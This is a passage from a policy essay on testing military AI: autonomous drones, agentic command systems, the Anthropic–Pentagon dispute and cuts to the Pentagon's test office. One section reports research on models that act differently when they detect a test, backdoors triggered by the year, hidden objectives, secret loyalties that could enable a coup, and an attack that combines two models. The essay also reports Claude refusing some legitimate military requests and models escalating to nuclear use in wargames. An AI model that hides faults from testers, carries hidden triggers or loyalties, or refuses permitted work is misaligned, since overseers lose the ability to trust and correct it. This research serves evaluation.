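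Official statements are vaguer. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) relays the ministry's June 2026 claim that a neural network lets Ukraine's mid-range drones identify and attack targets, and tell real equipment from decoys, in areas far behind the front where Russia jams navigation. The ministry also says that a human decides whether to use AI guidance. Both statements could be true of a drone that a person sends to a stretch of road and whose software then picks a truck, and the Pentagon would call that drone autonomous.

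Ukrainian experts describe something similar. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one said that an operator can guide a drone to the right area, where it searches for the target on its own, even without a link. The same expert thought it too early to talk about full autonomy and warned that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said that the army has "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

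The public record has no Ukrainian equivalent of the V2U wrecks. This may be partly because Ukraine publishes what it finds in Russian drones, while Ukrainian developers, according to CSIS, encrypt their software so that Russia can't read it.

### Combat as a test

Both countries now use the war to find out what works, which combines several stages of the sequence into one. The method has strengths. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming crippled it in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine over the next two years and developed a drone that could resist jamming and fly without GPS. Tests on a range could also have exposed the weakness, but only if they had included Russian-style jamming.

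The staged model worked as intended in 2024 with Shield AI's V-BAT, an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The V-BAT first flew on a Ukrainian range against seven jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery for rocket artillery to strike.

Russia mass-produces drones that have proved themselves at the front. Volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages, and the state paid for mass production once they had worked in combat. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya version, compared with about 400 of the far more expensive Lancets. Analysts cited in UNITED24 Media's *New Russian attack drone hunts targets without GPS or human control* thought Russia was testing the V2U the same way, which would make the shoppers in Velykyi Burluk part of the test.

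Combat produces poor statistics, mainly because it lacks a control group. Suppose AI guidance makes no difference, and every drone hits 80% of parked vehicles and 10% of moving ones. A unit saves its 100 AI drones for good opportunities, sending 90 at parked vehicles and 10 at moving ones. It sends 10 of its 100 ordinary drones at parked vehicles and 90 at moving ones. The AI drones get 73 hits and the ordinary ones 17, similar to the rates in CSIS's interviews. Real AI guidance probably does help, but those rates don't measure how much. A unit could find out by choosing each target first and then picking the type of drone at random.

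Missing video also makes success rates uncertain. If a unit launches 1,000 drones, gets no video of the outcome from 400 and sees 450 hits among the other 600, it may report a success rate of 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The drones with no video probably met the worst jamming and weather, so developers who retrain on the surviving video get the least data on the conditions where they need it most, which makes distribution shift worse. Removing the modem, as Russia did with the V2U, also removes the video, so the developers learn nothing from an attack unless another drone films it.

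Mistakes are the hardest to count. A burning truck looks the same on video whether it carried shells or food. The unit that fired has little reason to check, and often can't, because the wreck is behind enemy lines. Most of what the public knows about mistaken strikes by Russian AI drones comes from the Ukrainians under attack.

### How Ukraine approves weapons and shares data

Ukraine brings new weapons into official service through a procedure called codification, which also makes them easier to buy in bulk. According to CSIS, the authorities now codify guidance modules as separate products, in line with NATO standards, so the army can buy a module and fit it to many kinds of drone. In 2024 the army began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of nearly two million drones that Ukraine built that year.

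This is quick, but the module is only part of the weapon. ZIR System, which makes a target-recognition kit the size of a bar of soap, needs several weeks to a month to fit it to a new type of drone and must adjust it manually each time. A good test result on one airframe may not hold for another, as with the American drone wingmen.

Codification also doesn't in itself authorise software to choose targets. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so officials had no agreed point at which to require a stricter review like the Pentagon's. ZIR is already working towards drones that would search a zone and attack without any radio link. Its recogniser can label infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars, but recognising a minivan doesn't stop a drone from attacking it unless somebody also programs the drone not to. The ministry's September test,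 as reported, measured whether drones could hit an armoured vehicle. The ministry could easily add a minivan to the test and fail any drone that attacked it.

The ministry also contributes data from its huge store of battlefield footage. The military selects relevant parts and lets approved companies train their models on them inside a protected system. Small companies could never collect this much footage themselves. Developers mostly build small models for narrow tasks, which run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain when the Russians change their camouflage. But developers can use the footage to train a model to avoid mistakes only if somebody has found and labelled those mistakes, and drone crews have little to gain from reporting that they destroyed the wrong vehicle.

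## Language models and agents in command

An officer who used a language model to shorten a memo in March can paste in a list of enemy bridges in April and ask which to bomb first. Because the software is the same, nothing triggers the review that a staged process would require between office work and advice on targets. Arming a camera drone is harder to overlook, because somebody has to attach a weapon.

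### From office work to strike planning

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial language models, in December 2025 for everyday jobs such as research and drafting. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, which uses AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take a series of steps towards a goal, such as searching a database, running another program or passing part of the work to a second agent.

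The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". MeriTalk lists operational planning and "predictive targeting" among their uses. Only a month before Agent Network's launch, GovCIO Media described it as an effort to test and develop new capabilities.

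Agent Network grew out of the work behind Maven, not GenAI.mil. But Anthropic's model Claude shows how one product can spread from one kind of work to another. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025. ARI cites press reports that the military later used it in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the Iran war as part of Maven.

The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout Agent Network's development and fielding. The announcement doesn't specify a maximum error rate or who will do the testing. The Pentagon also says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its senior reviews probably don't apply.

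Simmons-Edler and colleagues would base extra oversight on what a system does. Their proposal covers any system that depends on machine learning, carries the risks that come with it, and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, even if a person approves everything. Agent Network would clearly qualify, while a program that drafts leave requests wouldn't. But it would be difficult to notice someone using the leave-request program for Agent Network's job. Software could flag prompts that mention targets, but the Pentagon would need to set that up before anyone entered one.

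### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

The most thorough public study of how to test such agents is by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the US, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. For each practice, they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test. This gave them eight assumptions in four groups, all of which agents weaken:

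| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A sample of behaviour can represent the rest | The agent makes up its own sequence of actions |
| Specification | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to look up |
| Specification | The connected systems stay the same | New tools, databases and agents can join later |
| Stability | Repeated trials measure the same process | Small early differences change every later step |
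| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memories change behaviour without an update |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composition | Tests of the parts predict the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| Supervision | An operator can understand and stop the system in time | The agents are fast, opaque and hand work to one another |

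Richard and colleagues think the weak point in an assurance case for an agent is the argument that connects the evidence to the claims. Even if an agent passes every test, the results may be of little use in predicting how it will behave in a headquarters three months later.

They inferred these problems from how agents work and ran no tests of their own. Secret programmes may have solutions that the public documents don't describe. Still, the point about memory hardly needs an experiment, since an agent that stores information between tasks is different after a month of use. But nobody has measured how much that change matters in a command post.

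Designers could restore some of the assumptions by erasing an agent's memory every night and keeping its list of tools unchanged. The agent would then be much easier to test but less useful to an officer who takes over at midnight and needs to know what happened during the day.

### A planning staff made of agents

One of the study's five scenarios involves a system that helps commanders plan a campaign. It receives an objective and hands parts of the work to three other agents, which plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. It then combines their answers into options for the commander.

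Suppose the objective is to reopen a strait. The strike agent produces a good plan for Tuesday, the intelligence agent one for Wednesday and the supply agent one for Thursday. Each agent would pass a test of its own job, but the combined plan sends aircraft out two days before their fuel arrives. If each agent picked independently from three equally suitable days, all three would choose the same day only one time in nine.

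A real system would presumably give its agents a shared date, but they could easily still have conflicting information about something less obvious, such as which airfield is open. Richard and colleagues point out that staff officers used to catch such conflicts when they talked to each other, so software that replaces those conversations also removes a check.

The system may also give two staffs different plans from identical information. This isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes updates hard to assess. If the old version recommends a northern landing in 60 of 100 runs and the new version does so in 55 of 100, testers can't tell whether the update changed how often the system recommends it. With that many runs, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance.

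A third problem is that the system can keep a conclusion in memory after it stops being true. Suppose the system reads on Monday that a harbour is mined and stores the conclusion "avoid the harbour". The navy clears the mines on Wednesday, but the conclusion stays in memory without the report that justified it, and every later plan avoids the harbour. The system's version number hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a retest. Testers who begin each trial with an empty memory would never see the fault.

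### What testing can still support

For the first three groups of assumptions, Richard and colleagues derived ten claims that a tester might try to support. They left supervision for later work because studying it requires experiments with human operators.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is reliable in a stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from that setting | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
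| Testers can spot a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Records of every step | No full definition of correct open-ended reasoning |
| Software blocks forbidden actions | Rules that it checks before each action | A commander's goal is often too vague to turn into a rule |
| Testers can tell a real change from random variation | Many runs of the same task | Good averages can hide unstable cases |
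| Testers can find what caused a change | Replays with altered memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach every affected record in time | Tracing of what depends on the wrong record | Harm can occur before the last copy changes |
| Test results for the parts hold for the whole | Tests of the assembled system | No standard public method for attacking it |
| Testers can observe what agents tell each other | Deliberately distorted messages | Structured formats for handing over work are still new |
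| Testers can trace an error to its source | Known errors planted in the system | Checks miss messages that are plausible but wrong |
| Testers can detect unplanned group behaviour | Continuous monitoring | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

The study concludes that narrow versions of the first four claims can still be supported once the methods mature. A broad claim, such as "this system gives sound military advice", has no such support.

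In the strait scenario, the testers could require the software to reject any option whose parts use different dates or airfields. That rule is simple enough to verify and would prevent the Tuesday strike without fuel, but it wouldn't show that reopening the strait on Thursday was a good idea.

Combining systems can also undo their safeguards. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe answers to less than 3% of requests from either of two language models alone, but succeeded 43% of the time by using them together. This shows why certifying three agents separately doesn't establish that they are safe as a team. The attacker was deliberately splitting up forbidden tasks, though, so the 43% figure doesn't predict how often a planning system would fail by accident.

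One proposed remedy is to make approval expire. An official might approve an AI planner for 30 days in one theatre and name an officer who must withdraw approval if the planner's behaviour changes. This is sensible, although nobody knows yet how large a change should trigger withdrawal.

### Language models in wargames

Researchers have used simulated crises to study what language models recommend. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used a model to play the leaders of eight fictional countries. On each simulated day, every leader chose from a list of actions that ran from negotiations to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation with five models and three starting situations, including one without a conflict.

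All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and they tended to build up arms. They rarely used nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date, but newer ones haven't made the concern go away:

- Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models hundreds of written foreign-policy scenarios. Some models were clearly more aggressive than others. The models also often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the US and Britain.
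- Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London made GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands.

These results may not carry over to a real command post. The models played heads of state with direct control of nuclear weapons, while Agent Network is supposed to give options to a commander. People also play recklessly in games, where nobody dies, so Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in the same simulated US–China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models' choices depended on the instructions they received.

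The 95% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Comparisons between models, or between countries, are more useful. If an AI planner recommends a blockade for one country and negotiations for another on the same facts, a commander should know about it, however artificial the test was. Comparisons between countries still need careful interpretation, because swapping the names also changes which allies and weapons the model associates with each side.

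### Models that behave differently in a test

Wargame results are also open to doubt because the model may recognise that it is in a wargame. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results can understate how often it would behave badly in real use.

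A hypothetical model might give dangerous advice in 1 of every 10 real uses but never when it recognises a test, which it does 99% of the time. Its failure rate in tests would then be only 1 in 1,000. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 would run 299 trials, and this model would have a 74% chance of passing them all. Running more trials would measure the failure rate in tests more precisely, not the rate in real use.

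A planted fault is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only under a certain condition. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the fault, and a real saboteur would choose a less obvious trigger.

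A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it. It can arise from sabotage or from training that accidentally rewards the wrong thing. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with such a goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only team limited to using the model as an ordinary customer would, without its internal data or training material. This result is a strong argument for the Pentagon to demand more access than an ordinary software licence gives, though one experiment with four teams can't show how much access is enough.

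Testing with material that closely resembles real work and continuing to check the model afterwards would also help, though neither can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

### Testing for loyalty

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that militaries check that their AI systems don't secretly serve anyone outside the lawful chain of command. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, the paper argues, and some will refuse. If AI systems took over enough of their work, a leader or a company insider could seize power with far fewer people by making the systems secretly loyal to him.

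In a basic test, testers could give a model the same order from a serving commander and from one who lost command the day before, then compare the responses. They could also check whether the model favours a particular official or supplier for no clear reason.

Critics can answer that today's systems mostly advise people, who could still refuse to take part in a coup. As described above, the tests can also miss a hidden loyalty, because a competent plotter would hide it behind a trigger that nobody thinks to try. In a real constitutional crisis, people may disagree about who is in charge. A model trained to judge this for itself might refuse a lawful order, which could be disastrous in a war.

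The first objection weakens as militaries automate more. The last is the most serious, but it applies mainly to letting the model decide. Testers can look for secret loyalties without training a model to rule on constitutional law.

The White House memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, addresses part of this risk by directing agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can significantly change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. But this does not protect against an official who secretly approves the change.

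### Who may call a model unready

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought in court over limits Anthropic had put on its model, Claude. Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, while they were discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's claim that it then dropped all but two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

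Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas".

The Pentagon argued that a commander has to know whether a tool will work when it is needed. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that sides with the Pentagon, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages. If those refusals happened during legitimate work, a test should count them as failures too. But they are a different problem from the ban on autonomous weapons, and better training might fix them without lifting the ban.

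On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found Claude to be a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation. That law requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that openly enforcing contract terms didn't qualify.
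- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulation.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the company's motives didn't matter under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that honestly enforces a restriction the government dislikes.

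Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not yet decided two days later, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The September decision is therefore the latest ruling, and the California judgment also stands.

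Neither court decided whether Claude is good enough to choose targets. A developer knows a great deal about how its model fails, and its warning should be taken seriously when it turns down business because its product isn't ready. But Anthropic doesn't know every mission or answer to voters. The Pentagon is accountable to elected leaders and has its own procedure for deciding whether an autonomous weapon is ready. If a company can enforce its own judgment through training, it can veto the decisions that procedure produces.

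A more workable arrangement would let the Pentagon decide, but require the developer to hand over its evidence of failures and require officials to record their reasons if they disagree. The ruling may discourage developers from being that open. National Law Review warns that even routine features, such as being able to send updates, could now cause a supplier to be considered a risk.

The Pentagon could also have treated Claude's uses separately, for example by keeping it for paperwork and removing it from strike planning. The court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of reviewing each system. That may have been reasonable in a contract dispute, but staged adoption depends on this kind of review.

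### The White House's orders on test methods

NSPM-11, issued three months after the ban on Claude, directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Under that policy, companies must not be able to disable a system that troops depend on. This rule protects a unit from losing its planning software during a battle. It could also prevent a developer from quickly switching off a version it has just found to be dangerous, unless the contract provides for this.

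The requirement that the government approve significant changes could make testing easier. A commercial model can change overnight, and testers who don't know about the update can't decide whether old results still apply. The requirement would not address changes in an agent's memory, which happen without the company's involvement.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The Pentagon was to act through the director of the National Security Agency. Two White House officials would review the methods before any publication. Some may stay secret, so outsiders may never be able to check whether they address the gaps that Richard and colleagues describe.

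Agencies had the same 120 days to speed up their purchase of the most advanced models. The memorandum does not require them to wait for the new test methods before using those models.

Its definition of robustness is demanding because it includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". To test a planning agent against that definition, evaluators would have to give it outdated memories and false messages, withhold some reports, and check whether its advice gets worse. They might do this at the AI test range that the White House wants for national security work. The range is one item in a plan for more computing power, and it depends on funding from Congress.

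## Who runs the tests, and what happens when speed is ordered

Better test methods are of little use unless somebody has the time and the freedom to apply them. Four kinds of organisation share this work in the United States:

| Organisation | Its part in testing | Who it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Plans and pays for tests, and gives testers the data they need | The service's head of acquisition |
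| Service test agency | Runs operational tests with typical users | The leaders of its service |
| DOT&E | Approves test plans for weapons on its oversight list and judges the results | The defense secretary and Congress |
| Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) | Writes guidance on AI testing and supplies tools | The under secretary for research, since August 2025 |

A programme manager is immediately in trouble for delivering late, but may have changed jobs before anyone discovers that a delivered weapon is flawed. The service's test agency doesn't build the weapon, but it is part of the service that wants it.

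This can affect the results even if nobody lies, because testers constantly make judgement calls. A weapon that fails in 1 of 10 shots has about a 5% chance of getting through 29 scored shots without a failure. If the team blames half the failures on faulty range equipment and repeats those shots, the chance rises to about 21%.

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The office can't simply veto a weapon, as the Predator's use in combat showed. But without the office, Congress might have heard only the Air Force testers' more favorable assessment of that drone.

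The AI office is in a more awkward position, because it is supposed to both spread AI and make it trustworthy. An announcement carried by Soldier Systems (2026) describes a Super Intelligence Office, apparently the same office under a new name, whose job is to deliver tools "at speed and scale".

### What the AI test manual requires

The main rules for operational tests of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. The manual is probably still in force, since a newer department instruction still requires testers to follow the manual's governing policy and two other manuals under that policy.

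The manual divides data into four sets:

- Training data teaches the model. Testers may not use it to judge how well the model will work in the field.
- Validation data comes from the same source and helps developers adjust the model.
- Test data measures the finished model. Developers and testers share it.
- Independent test data stays hidden from the developers. It has to include unfamiliar conditions and leave room for misleading inputs.

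The last set prevents a model from passing by memory. Suppose the tank recogniser must label 85% of pictures correctly. If it labels only 80% of new pictures correctly but memorised 40% of the test pictures during training, it would score 88% and pass.

Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical details, and have a plan for after fielding that includes criteria for retesting. Testers must try to deceive the model, and check whether operators can predict what the system will do and notice when it misbehaves. Such a test could have been very useful for the Patriot missile system before 2003.

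The manual sets no minimum score or number of trials, so a programme can satisfy much of it with good paperwork and a small test. More importantly, it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, which leaves out AI pilots that learn by trial and error and the language models that the Pentagon is now putting into planning and targeting. The general rules on operational testing should still cover them. It was reasonable to admit in 2024 that test procedures weren't mature, but the Pentagon has since adopted generative AI widely without waiting for those procedures.

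### The cut at the independent test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In his memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. A year later, according to the Office of Senator Warren, the Pentagon had not produced an analysis to justify the cut.

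The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 82 of them filled, so the order removed 76% of the posts, or 63% of the people. The office was back up to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of posts for land warfare fell from 19 to 5, and for air warfare from 14 to 6.

DOT&E also dropped about a third of the programmes it oversaw, from 265 to 173. GAO found several reasons, including finished tests, cancelled programmes and the office's view that some programmes no longer needed oversight. Because the list shrank, the load rose only from about 3.2 programmes per civilian to 3.8 per post, rather than to 5.9. These ratios understate the change because they don't count the office's contractor support, which Hegseth also ended.

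The stoppage cut staff off from a central store of test data for about two months, GAO reported in June 2026. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover programmes outside their expertise and that there were gaps in electronic warfare expertise. Those gaps matter because jamming is the main reason armies want autonomous drones. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

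Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

So far there is no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a serious fault that the smaller office missed. That isn't very reassuring, because fewer people are looking for faults and the public can no longer read what they find. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes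 decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

The worry about AI is plausible for new reports, but foreign intelligence services have had years to download the old ones. Voters, journalists and outside researchers lose the most, since they learned from such reports that the F-35's simulator had 65 deficiencies and that the Predator couldn't fly in rain.

### The October 2026 audit

The AI office had staffing problems of its own. For an audit published on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the answers:

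- Six had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four had no requirements that matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six projects that found risks may be the better-run ones, because the purpose of looking for risks is to find them. An automatic target recogniser with no known operational risks would worry me more than one with a long list of them. The three uncertain answers on monitoring are harder to excuse. If nobody monitors a model in use, its users may not notice that the enemy has changed its camouflage until the model has made many mistakes.

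The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO warned that the ten it reviewed can't be taken to represent the rest. Even if auditors had drawn the ten at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent with uncertainty in anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to summer 2025, so some teams may have made monitoring plans since.

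The evidence about the AI office is firmer because it comes from the office's own officials and documents. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

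The plan leaves most of the work to the services and agencies, so three people don't have to review all 378 projects, which they couldn't do. But the services and agencies need somewhere to take their problems. The council meant for this didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations said that in that time they ran into difficulties that cooperation could have eased.

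Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's summary of the audit, mentions an Air Force complaint that companies disclose too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to get this information, but a programme office that didn't put it in the contract has little leverage to obtain it later.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It hadn't carried them out by 22 October, only eight days later.

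### The case for speed

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth called for an "AI first" force, set new deadlines and told the department to measure what AI contributes to its missions. In a speech that month, he argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend.

The argument for speed should be taken seriously because waiting can also kill people. Suppose a counter-drone gun would save one life a month at a base, but testing it would take three months, during which three people would die without it. Suppose also that the test would find any fault that would make the gun shoot down a helicopter with 20 people on board. If the chance of such a fault is 20%, testing saves four lives on average and is worth the delay. If the chance is 10%, testing saves only two, and the base should install the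 gun immediately.

Before testing, nobody knows how likely a fault is. The base may also have a third option of installing the gun now, switching it off whenever a helicopter is nearby, and testing it in the meantime.

Some of the Pentagon's testing is also slow for bad reasons. *Weapon Systems Testing* (Oakley, 2026) reports that the rules for most weapons spending largely leave out good commercial practice, such as involving testers early and testing in short, repeated rounds. *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, 2025) counts 13 recommendations for fixing this. The think tank CNAS (2025) wants test safety rules to reflect the different risk to human life when a machine has no crew. These changes could save time without producing less evidence, but they would be harder to carry out with fewer testers, because early involvement takes people.

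In November 2025 Hegseth described his wider aim: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That is a good trade if the worst outcome is money wasted on a drone that doesn't work, but a poor one if soldiers discover a fault that a skipped test would have revealed.

His counter-drone memo of September 2026 takes the same approach to weapons that protect bases. Besides the ten-day limit for legal reviews, it allows interim approvals and the reuse of test data. The corrected copy, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force, according to Vincent.

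Recording the harm caused by delay is a good idea, since an official who refuses a request rarely sees the attack that approval might have stopped. But if officials have to explain only their refusals, a cautious official has an incentive to approve everything. The Pentagon could correct for this by also recording approvals that went wrong.

The corrected copy also routes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The task force exists to get counter-drone equipment to troops, so its adviser will probably feel more pressure to avoid delays.

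### When old test results can be reused

Reusing test data is often sensible. Manual 5000.101 tells testers to make the most of all relevant data, including the manufacturer's tests and simulations. Repeating a good test only because another service ran it wastes time testers could spend on something new.

Whether old results carry over depends on what has changed and what the new user wants to know. These are some examples for counter-drone weapons:

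| Old evidence | New use | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| An explosive shell's effect on a small drone | The same shell and drone at another base | Yes, mostly |
| A radar's false alarms in an empty desert | A base beside an airport | No, because far more harmless aircraft fly there |
| A jammer's success against radio-controlled drones | Drones that find their own targets | No, because they may not need a radio link |
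| A recogniser's results before retraining | The retrained version | Only if developers can show what changed |
| One crew's success in stopping bad shots | A new crew with a different screen | No, because the test measured the people too |

A short local test can check whether results carry over. Suppose the Army found no failures in 299 desert trials of an interceptor, which rules out failure rates above 1 in 100. The Navy wants to use it on the coast. If sea spray raises the failure rate to 1 in 10, 29 coastal trials have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If none fails, the Navy has good evidence that the coastal failure rate isn't that high, but it still can't claim 1 in 100 for the coast.

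Anyone who reuses the data also needs all of it. Suppose a weapon hits its target half the time, and its maker runs five test days of ten shots each but submits only the best day. That day has about a 25% chance of showing at least eight hits. An independent office can guard against this by demanding results from the other four days, but only if its staff have time to ask.

Interim approval works best when it covers a limited area and expires after a short period. Without an expiry date, a busy unit has little reason to finish the tests, because it already has the weapon.

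### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone work together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo from the team setting up the command. The team wants the command to begin work by 1 October 2027 and planned to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January.

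Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of what the Army or Navy does for itself. The details are unsettled, but the team was due to talk to Congress by the end of December about powers to buy equipment. A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, the defense secretary will probably delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

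The command's approved mission is to work with the forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed equipment in large numbers. The mission doesn't mention testing, which leaves open who would run the operational tests. The command's drones are still subject to the existing rules, including the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 for weapons that select their own targets.

A single headquarters for drones could improve testing. The services could share ranges, jammers and footage, and the Army could learn within days about a fault the Marines had found. The danger is that the same commander would choose the drones, buy them and be responsible for how quickly troops get them. The services have a similar conflict of interest, but each has a test agency separate from its programme offices. The new command could use one of those agencies or set up its own, and Congress could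 require that before giving it the power to buy weapons.
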